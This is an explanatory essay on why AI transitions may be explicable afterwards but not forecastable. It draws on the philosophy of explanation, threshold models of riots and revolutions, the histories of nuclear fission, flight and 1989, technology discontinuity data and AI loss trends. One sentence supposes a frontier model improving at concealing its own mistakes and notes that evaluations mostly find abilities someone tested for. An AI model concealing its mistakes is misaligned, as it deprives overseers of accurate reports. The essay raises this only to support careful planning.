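# Planning for AI transitions that can be explained afterwards but not forecast beforehand

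## Why a change can be explained afterwards and still not be forecast

An AI transition is a large change in what AI systems can do, or in how a society uses or governs them, that happens quickly compared with the time institutions need to respond. Governments and AI companies prepare for these transitions with laws, staff, budgets and technical safeguards, most of which take months or years to put in place. Many transitions look obvious afterwards, yet hardly anyone could have said beforehand when they would come or what form they would take. Planners who wait for a reliable forecast may still be waiting when the change arrives, but if they trust a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong, they may pay for the wrong safeguard or pass a law that is very hard to repeal.

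Even if historians can show why a change had to happen, it may not follow that forecasters with better data would have seen the causes beforehand. That depends on how explanation relates to prediction, which philosophers of science argued about for some twenty years after 1948.

### Is an explanation just a late prediction?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On their account, an explanation deduces a description of an event from particular conditions and general laws. For example, when a mercury thermometer is dipped in hot water, the column drops briefly before it climbs. The conditions are a glass tube, mercury and hot water, and the laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail the drop and then the rise. A prediction is the same argument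 made before anyone has observed the event. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless its premises, if considered in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration".

Many everyday explanations fail this test, as Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" would not have let anyone predict the accident. They also discussed the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to one large speculator in New Orleans who grew alarmed at the size of his holdings and began to sell, after which smaller speculators panicked and followed. This explanation relies on regularities in how people behave when their money is at risk, and Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that nobody could yet state those regularities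 precisely.

Michael Scriven replied in 1959 that some good science explains events without being able to predict them. The main case was evolutionary biology. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* recounts that Scriven placed the field's purpose "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction". After a flood, a biologist can say why the animals that could swim left more descendants, even if nobody could have predicted the flood. Scriven's best-known example is a mayor who developed paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Untreated syphilis explains the mayor's paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so the sensible forecast for any one patient is that they won't. Cleland's *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* finds that scientists who reconstruct particular past events often accept a hypothesis that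 has led to no successful predictions, and rarely drop one because a prediction failed.

Scriven argued that a person who knocks a table and spills ink on the carpet can explain the stain with complete certainty and no knowledge of physics. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, answered that such an explanation still implies a general claim, that knocks of this sort usually have results of this sort. He added that no known law would let us infer the stain's size and shape from the knock, and that nobody would accept the knock as an explanation of them. This may be the most useful remark in the exchange for planners, because accounts of revolutions and technical breakthroughs usually have the same limit. They explain roughly why something of the kind happened, but not its particular scale and form, which planners needed to know beforehand.

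By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the idea that explanation and prediction are symmetrical. Douglas thinks they went too far, and argues that an explanation earns its scientific standing by generating new, testable predictions. It seems fair to ask this of any account of the last surprise before basing a plan on it. The older idea still helps to locate the problem, because it held that an explanation could have served as a prediction if its premises had been known in time. Those premises can be unavailable in time because the outcome depends on differences too small to measure, because people are hiding the deciding facts, or because the change depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.

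### Small differences, large outcomes

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people milling around a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. (In AI policy, "threshold" usually means the value of a measurement, or the described capability, at which a response is due.) The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

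If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window breaks as before, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has moved only from 49.50 to 49.51, so no survey would tell the two crowds apart.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(r) stays one person ahead of r until everyone has joined, but in the altered crowd the two are equal once one person is rioting. Because a neat row of thresholds is artificial, Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varied only its standard deviation. The final number of rioters rises gradually to around six as the standard deviation approaches about 12.2, then jumps to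 nearly 100 just past that point.

Even a perfect survey of thresholds across a whole city might not help much in forecasting a riot. Suppose the city has the even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. About another 14 per cent will contain one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so that person riots alone. Roughly half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, but the same city could produce a large riot on another evening. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals after the large riot and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens when only one person rioted, and both reports would be wrong about who was in the crowd.

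This is a thought experiment, and in its simple form everyone can see everyone else and nobody who joins leaves. It also does not show that all collective behaviour is unpredictable. When Granovetter and co-workers let friends count for more than strangers, the altered crowd stayed quiet, rarely exceeding five to ten rioters, whereas the original crowd, which had rioted in full, now usually produced a single rioter. A forecaster could work out which outcomes are fragile and which are sturdy, but only by knowing the thresholds beforehand.

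### Facts that people hide

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) offers a theory of why revolutions take everyone by surprise, starting from the observation that people often have good reason to conceal their thresholds. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that same year, again with little warning. In the theory, each citizen has a private view of the regime, x, between 0 for the government and 1 for the opposition, and must choose a public side. Siding with a party brings more reward and safety the more support that party seems to have, but saying what you don't believe compromises your integrity. If S is the share of support people expect the opposition to have, then backing the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) and backing the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x), where f and F stand for reputation and N for integrity. All three functions rise with the quantity in their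 brackets. A citizen switches to the opposition when the second sum exceeds the first. The value of S at which this happens is the citizen's threshold, and it is lower the more they privately dislike the regime.

While the opposition looks weak, hardly anyone joins it, so it keeps looking weak. Citizens know their own views and perhaps those of close friends, but nobody can see how many others would join if a few people joined first. A minor event can therefore lead a few people to join, and then many more, when neither the government nor its opponents expected it.

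Iran is Kuran's main case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile, privately doubted that the Shah would fall. His aides were so unsure of victory that in December 1978 they were still searching for somewhere he could live once France stopped letting him stay. All of these people had excellent information and a lot to lose if they misjudged the situation. The theory is weakest in its evidence about private opinion. Much of that evidence comes from accounts written after the revolution, when anyone who had served the old regime had a motive to claim they had secretly opposed it all along. Kuran acknowledges this in a note.

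The same theory explains why the event looks inevitable later. Once it is safe to complain, people voice so many grievances that a writer can build almost any explanation from them. Hindsight bias adds to this effect, because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how likely it looked beforehand. In experiments, training has reduced this error but not removed it. One popular account blamed the Iranian revolution on disappointment when the country's oil revenues declined after 1975. Kuran replied that global economic shocks in the same decade severely hurt some groups in Turkey, Brazil and India, but no revolution followed there. Because the explanation fits those countries equally well, it would have been no use as a forecast.

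A planner can at least look for hidden facts, because they already exist. In the late 1980s, researchers at the Allensbach Institute in Germany were developing ways to detect shifts in private opinion, and Kuran thought such data might one day improve the prediction of revolutions. But announcing that a country is close to revolt could undermine the prediction, because the announcement may set off the revolt or frighten the government into preventing it.

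### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper described a further obstacle to forecasting, which no amount of looking would remove if he was right. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to know where history is heading, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot predict by scientific methods how our knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history. The argument depends on the second premise, and the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper also offered a stricter proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

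The argument shows only that no one can know the content of a discovery in advance, and forecasters can often say useful things without knowing it. An engineer may reasonably expect cheaper computer chips in five years with no idea how anyone will make them. Besides, a discovery changes history only when a society takes it up, and that depends on needs and abilities that a forecaster can study today.

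But Popper would have warned the engineer that a falling price is only a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated trends from laws, because a law holds universally while a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but societies are not isolated and don't repeat themselves. Popper thought we can still make conditional predictions about societies, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". These are very useful to a planner, who can work out what to do about Y without knowing when X will happen.

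### Unforecast or unforecastable?

A change is merely unforecast if people could have predicted it from the information available but did not. It is unforecastable if nobody could have predicted its timing, kind or consequence well enough to act on the prediction, given what anyone could have known at the time.

The fall of the Tsar in February 1917 seems to have had some causes that could have been forecast and others that could not. By Kuran's account, the regiments that normally guarded Petrograd were at the front, and their replacements were mostly raw recruits who shared the mood of the city. The authorities knew whom they had sent away and could have asked whether the new men would obey an order to move against a crowd, so the collapse of the garrison looks at least partly forecastable. But nobody could have predicted, a few months earlier, the combination of events on the day the uprising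 began. Rumours of a food shortage had filled the streets with queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day.

The two failures call for different spending, because better information can fix one but only readiness to respond helps with the other. After any surprise, officials have an interest in calling it unforecastable, and their critics, influenced by hindsight bias, will insist that the signs were obvious. Whether a forecast is good enough to act on also depends on the decision. A forecast accurate to within five years may be fine for deciding how many specialists to train but useless for deciding when to halt a particular training run.

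### Timing, kind and consequence

Planners usually know something about a coming change, even if they don't know everything. For example, people can already describe an AI system that could run a whole research programme without human direction, from choosing the questions to checking the results. They may even agree that it is coming but differ by many years about the date. Uncertainty about timing alone is the easiest kind to plan for, because the planner can write the response in advance and tie it to the event instead of to a date. Such a rule is called a trigger, and it requires somebody to keep watching for the event.

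Uncertainty about the kind of change is harder to plan for. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) may be sure that the next version will be better without knowing whether it will improve most at persuading people, planning laboratory work or concealing its own mistakes. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, mostly find abilities that somebody thought to test for. Planners cannot realistically write a detailed response to each possibility, but they can test widely and maintain standing capacity, meaning staff, legal powers, information and equipment that are ready before anyone knows what they will be needed for.

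Sometimes people can forecast an AI ability and when it will arrive, but not its consequences. Suppose AI agents can file lawsuits, planning objections and benefit appeals for almost nothing. Courts might receive more claims than they can handle, raise their fees, or use AI clerks to keep up. Which of these happens depends on how claimants, lawyers and judges react to one another, much as in Granovetter's square. Disputes about consequences often end in deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on how things work or how likely each outcome is. Popper advised people planning in ignorance to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they can notice and correct unintended effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach under the name "piecemeal social engineering". A court could let AI agents file one type of claim for a year and count the claims it receives.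 This works when harm builds slowly enough to notice and people can still reverse it, but it offers little protection against a harm that is permanent the first time it happens.

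## What past technological and political surprises show

Hindsight bias makes later recollections unreliable, so the best evidence on whether anyone could have forecast a change comes from records made beforehand. Good records survive for nuclear energy, powered flight and the East European revolutions of 1989. These records also show what people gained by preparing early.

### Nuclear energy

At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, described a quarter of a century of work on transforming atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the talk in *Nature*, included a warning to anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported the talk in New Zealand two days later, under the heading "A theory exploded".

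Rutherford had decent grounds for doubting that atomic energy could be put to use. The talk concerned nuclei split by protons from a new accelerator, and the physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares getting energy that way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. But Rutherford also said of controlling atomic energy for commercial use, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so", which covers every possible method. According to the *Nature* report, the neutron, discovered the year before, was certain to prove a powerful research tool, and neutrons later made it possible to release atomic energy through a chain reaction.

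Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in London. He realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron split its nucleus, each of those could split another nucleus. The number of nuclei splitting would double at every step, reaching more than 10²⁰ after sixty-seven doublings. Szilard had no evidence that such an element existed, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the idea, and he persuaded the British government to keep it secret by warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists thought the proposed reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time.

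After several years of failed candidates, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That month in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium. Szilard sent a telegram in January to reinstate the patent.

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls fission "obvious in retrospect", although the world's physicists and chemists missed it for four years. The chemist Ida Noddack had proposed it in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Once news of fission spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. The bomb therefore looks nearly impossible to forecast before December 1938, even for the person who had thought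 about it most, but much easier to forecast a month later.

Experts still disagreed widely about whether a bomb was practical. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, who worked with Joliot in Paris, estimated that an explosion would need 44 tons of uranium. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, considering fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, estimated a pound or two. The actual figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, said that meant 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, objected that 10 per cent isn't remote if it could kill you. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

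Szilard's main precaution was secrecy. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot that he might cable a request to withhold results. When no cable came for weeks, the French team assumed he had dropped the idea, and they published evidence that fission releases neutrons. At the end of March Szilard's group proposed that physicists send papers to journals to establish priority but delay the printing. British physicists and a group in Washington agreed, but Joliot refused, partly because a press agency had wrongly reported that the Americans had already published the key result. The next French paper, in April, prompted official research in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

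Szilard had more success in keeping results secret in 1940. Fermi had measured how few neutrons carbon absorbs, showing that it could be used in a reactor. Columbia asked him not to publish. German scientists later made the same measurement badly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. By that summer a committee of American physicists was vetting every paper on fission. Harrington (1940) meanwhile reassured readers of *Scientific American* in *Don't Worry It Can't Happen*. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's reactor in Chicago, built with graphite, a form of carbon, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction (OSTI, *CP-1 Goes Critical*).

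*New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's investigation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat. This may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. His 1934 patent neither stopped the technology from spreading nor alerted the military. The letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, but MIRI doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. When British scientists sent a report on how to build a bomb, the committee's chairman filed it away, and a physicist had to fly in from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The United States then spent over a hundred times as much on the bomb in three years as it had in the previous three.

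Szilard's five-year head start left him with a plan. The scheme he proposed in 1939 was close to one he had sketched for the head of physics at Oxford in 1935, so he could act within weeks of hearing about fission. But he lacked the authority to make anyone follow it. The French team believed that only a couple of refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the proposal, and might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or a leading American.

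### Powered flight

On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on take-off. Two days later the *New York Times* guessed in an editorial that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one million to ten million years. The astronomer Simon Newcomb also published a sceptical article that month. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in North Carolina sixty-nine days after the editorial, on 17 December. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

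The Wrights had been doubtful too. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. This is a recollection, and it makes a good story, so it may be a little unreliable. But 1901 had been a discouraging year, in which their glider produced much less lift than the published tables implied.

By the autumn of 1903 the Wright brothers had tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and corrected the published lift tables. They had made hundreds of glides in 1902 in a machine they could steer in all three dimensions, and had since worked out how much thrust an engine and propellers would have to supply. Somebody who had seen all this could reasonably have expected a powered flight within a year or two, but the press and most scientists didn't forecast one. The *Times* editorial writer, who didn't know about much of this work,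 had treated the failure of the best-funded project as evidence about every project.

The Wright brothers' flights took more than four years to be widely recognized. Few newspapers reported the first ones, and some that did got the facts badly wrong. In October 1905, Wilbur flew about 24 miles in circles over a field in Ohio. *Scientific American* doubted the reports the following January, partly because it thought American journalists would have found out about anything so remarkable. The Wrights added to the doubt by not flying between late 1905 and the spring of 1908, for fear that competitors would copy them. Most doubts ended only when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908.

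Governments had made some preparations for flight. The US War Department gave Langley $50,000 in 1898, but the ridicule that followed his crashes made officials wary of inventors with aeroplanes. The Army turned the Wrights away in 1905. At the Hague conference of 1899, governments also agreed to ban dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, but only for five years. The ban lapsed while most people still didn't believe that aeroplanes existed. When a second conference renewed it in 1907, Germany and France did not join.

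The effects of flight came later still. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares the first Wright aircraft with ocean liners. The aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909, so even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained both speed and range. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, travelling about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone tracking only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have seen no sign of this progress until the record jumped that year.

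### The revolutions of 1989

In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still stand in fifty or even a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. The Wall opened on 9 November. By the end of the year communist governments had lost their monopoly on power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania, and Bulgaria's long-time leader had lost office.

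Some of the causes of the East German government's collapse were public well before it happened. Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million and that nations should be free to choose their own systems. In May 1989 Hungary began to take down the fence on its Austrian border. In June the Polish opposition won almost every seat it was allowed to contest. By that summer an observer could reasonably have forecast big changes in Poland and Hungary. Hardly anyone inferred that East Germany would follow within months, though a Soviet refusal to send tanks removed the main support for all of these governments.

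A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Kuran reported in a later article that 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 per cent said they had been completely surprised. Given hindsight bias, the true share who expected it was probably even lower. This fits Kuran's theory that people who hide their opinions also hide the chance of a revolution from one another.

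The sociologist Opp found in other surveys from 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. They may have remembered more confidence than they had felt. But if the finding is right, the people who brought about the change were also poor forecasters, and their optimism helped lead them to protest.

Political scientists also failed to predict the upheaval in Eastern Europe around 1989 and the Arab uprisings of 2011. Walters and Howard (2014) compare the scholarship on both in *Explaining the Unexpected*. They don't blame political scientists for failing to predict such unusual events, but argue that trends within the discipline had left it badly prepared even to explain them.

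Two long-standing legal provisions were West Germany's most useful preparation for reunification. Its constitution of 1949 let other parts of Germany join the federal republic, and its law treated East Germans as citizens. When thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary in 1989, they could get West German passports and settle immediately, and in October 1990 East Germany joined under the existing article. Neither provision depended on forecasting when it would be needed. From 1952 a council of experts also planned in more detail how to merge the two economies. But the government closed it in 1975, when reunification seemed remote, and officials had to design the currency union of July 1990 in a few months.

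East Germany's government had prepared heavily for unrest. Its secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and armed units were waiting in Leipzig on 9 October when some 70,000 people marched. The units did not intervene. They had the means to break up the march, but local leaders were unwilling to order it and got no clear instruction from Berlin.

### How often does progress jump?

Three stories can't show how common such surprises are. The best attempt at a count for technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in 2020. They looked for cases where a measure of technology suddenly moved far ahead of its previous trend, and expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress. If a measure last stood at y₀, had been rising by g units a year, and reached y after t years, then

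size of jump = (y − y₀)/g − t.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, and five years later it reached 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had been growing exponentially, the researchers extended an exponential curve instead of a straight line. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. They called a jump of either size robust if they judged that it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the old trend.

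Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten or more years' worth of progress, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years' worth. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
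| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
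| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous steamship that never filled its holds and lost money for years. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, but Grace found no clear sign that they made explosives cheaper. Other famous inventions barely changed the trends. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend, partly because the previous drug was already effective, though very unpleasant to take.

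The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher measures it against. Warships in the British navy had been growing faster and faster, on something like a hyperbola. Measured against that curve instead of an exponential one, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The researchers expect that their data contain many small errors, and Grace used her own judgement to make decisions about robustness. She would still be surprised if better data moved more than three events on or off the list.

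Forecasters could have predicted at least one of these jumps. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Before 1957, rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aircraft. Anyone following both trends could have worked out that once rockets had the range, the time needed to deliver a weapon would drop abruptly from hours to minutes.

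### Cases chosen because they surprised

Collections of famous expert mistakes leave out the times when experts called something impossible and were right, so they can't show how often expert dismissals fail. That would require a list of everything experts had dismissed. In March 1989, for example, two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar. Most physicists soon dismissed the claim, and they were right. Szilard's record has the same problem. He is famous because a chain reaction proved possible, while people with equally thin evidence for ideas that failed have mostly been forgotten.

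The AI Impacts count reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers asked for suggestions of sudden progress and investigated the promising ones, so they describe their frequencies as something like an upper bound for technology in general. Some trends had short records and may have contained jumps that nobody found. Missed jumps would make the frequencies too low, but probably by less than the selection of promising cases makes them too high.

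Some large changes have followed a trend closely. Cheap solar power surprised many governments, but it could have been forecast. Since the 1970s the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total installed capacity doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth. A forecaster who extended this trend would have done well for decades, provided they also had a reasonable idea of how fast people would install panels. Most experts didn't extend it. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford later collected 2,905 projections from energy models for the decade after 2010. The average projected fall in solar costs was 2.6 per cent a year, and none exceeded 6 per cent. Costs fell by about 15 per cent a year.

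Other predicted transitions arrived late or not at all. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Twenty years later, nobody was close to building a fusion power station. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the champion in a match until 1997. A government that had reorganised its energy system around Bhabha's date would have wasted a great deal of money. Together with the Rutherford example, these cases suggest that experts are unreliable about the timing of breakthroughs in both directions, so it would be a mistake to conclude that whatever they dismiss is probably about to happen.

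### Does the base rate carry over to AI?

Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, according to Grace. At that rate, a given trend would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a decade. But many of the trends include centuries in which little happened, which lowers the average. Measured per new data point instead of per year, the rate was 1.4 per cent. A field that sets ten new records a year would then have about a 13 per cent chance of a large robust jump each year. AI sets records quickly, so its estimated chance of a jump depends heavily on which rate is used, and the historical data don't show which is right. Both rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the trends were chosen for appearing to contain jumps.

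The measure is also awkward for AI. If some ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement all at once, and a hundred-year jump requires a factor of about 10³⁰. Almost no advance could count as large by this measure, even though two or three ordinary years of such progress might overwhelm institutions. Neither of the two AI cases in the study counts as a discontinuity, but both led to transitions that matter to a planner. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out, yet over that period they went from losing to strong amateurs to beating every human player. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won a major competition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, but it persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

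How often a trend jumps also seems to depend on what it measures. Trends in a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Jumps were rarer in measures close to the purpose of the whole activity. Scores on a narrow AI test might therefore jump more often than a broad index of usefulness, but this is a guess from a small and uneven sample.

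The finding most directly useful for planning is that fairly sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress tended to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, after the first of a new family of superconductors appeared in 1986, the record temperature rose from around 30 kelvin to about 125 in two years. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. If it holds, a planner who sees an AI trend jump should not assume that the old pace will resume from a higher level, and should shorten the time allowed for the next response.

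## Checking which parts of AI progress can be forecast

Before relying on a forecast of AI progress, a planner can check how earlier forecasts of the same quantity turned out. This requires forecasts written down beforehand with a number and a date. It also helps to convert errors into time, because it is hard to judge how much it matters that a test score came out at 75 per cent instead of 60. If a level of ability arrived three years early, a planner can see that a safeguard due in two years' time would have been late.

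Forecasts of AI progress have been much more accurate for some quantities than for others. Developers have predicted the results of some training runs very accurately, and one-year forecasts of test scores have often been close, but most AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by decades.

### Training loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then over N tokens

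loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this case.

Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power and data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described how the company predicted that model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But such a curve holds only for a particular training method. To forecast the loss of the best model in two years, one must also guess how much computing power companies will buy and which methods they will discover. Popper's argument about future knowledge applies to the guess about methods.

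In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He hopes that developers will use loss as a shared safety measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

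There may be a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. Much of this was public knowledge, but an outsider who knew about the failure would still have struggled to predict when OpenAI would fix it. Toby Ord, who wrote the study of the atomic bomb discussed earlier, suspects that the shape of the graph comes partly from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

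Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously.

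Broader measures of capability departed from their trend at a different time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, but no such change on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. In a later addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist split one capability index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

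In 2026, loss broke from its trend but two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If that is right, a planner would have needed the indexes to see most of the progress of 2024 and loss to see the change in 2026.

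### How steady improvement can produce a sudden ability

Planners usually care about particular abilities, such as finding a security flaw without help, and these have often seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects examples. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply only in the larger versions.

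Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Researchers had usually graded arithmetic as right or wrong, so an answer with one wrong digit scored the same as nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that in a large collection of language tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

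The effect is easy to reproduce with a task of many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each new model halves the error rate per step, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The success rate on the whole task then rises from about 0.5 per cent to 8, 28 and 53. Someone testing only whole tasks would see almost no successes for years and then a working system within two or three models.

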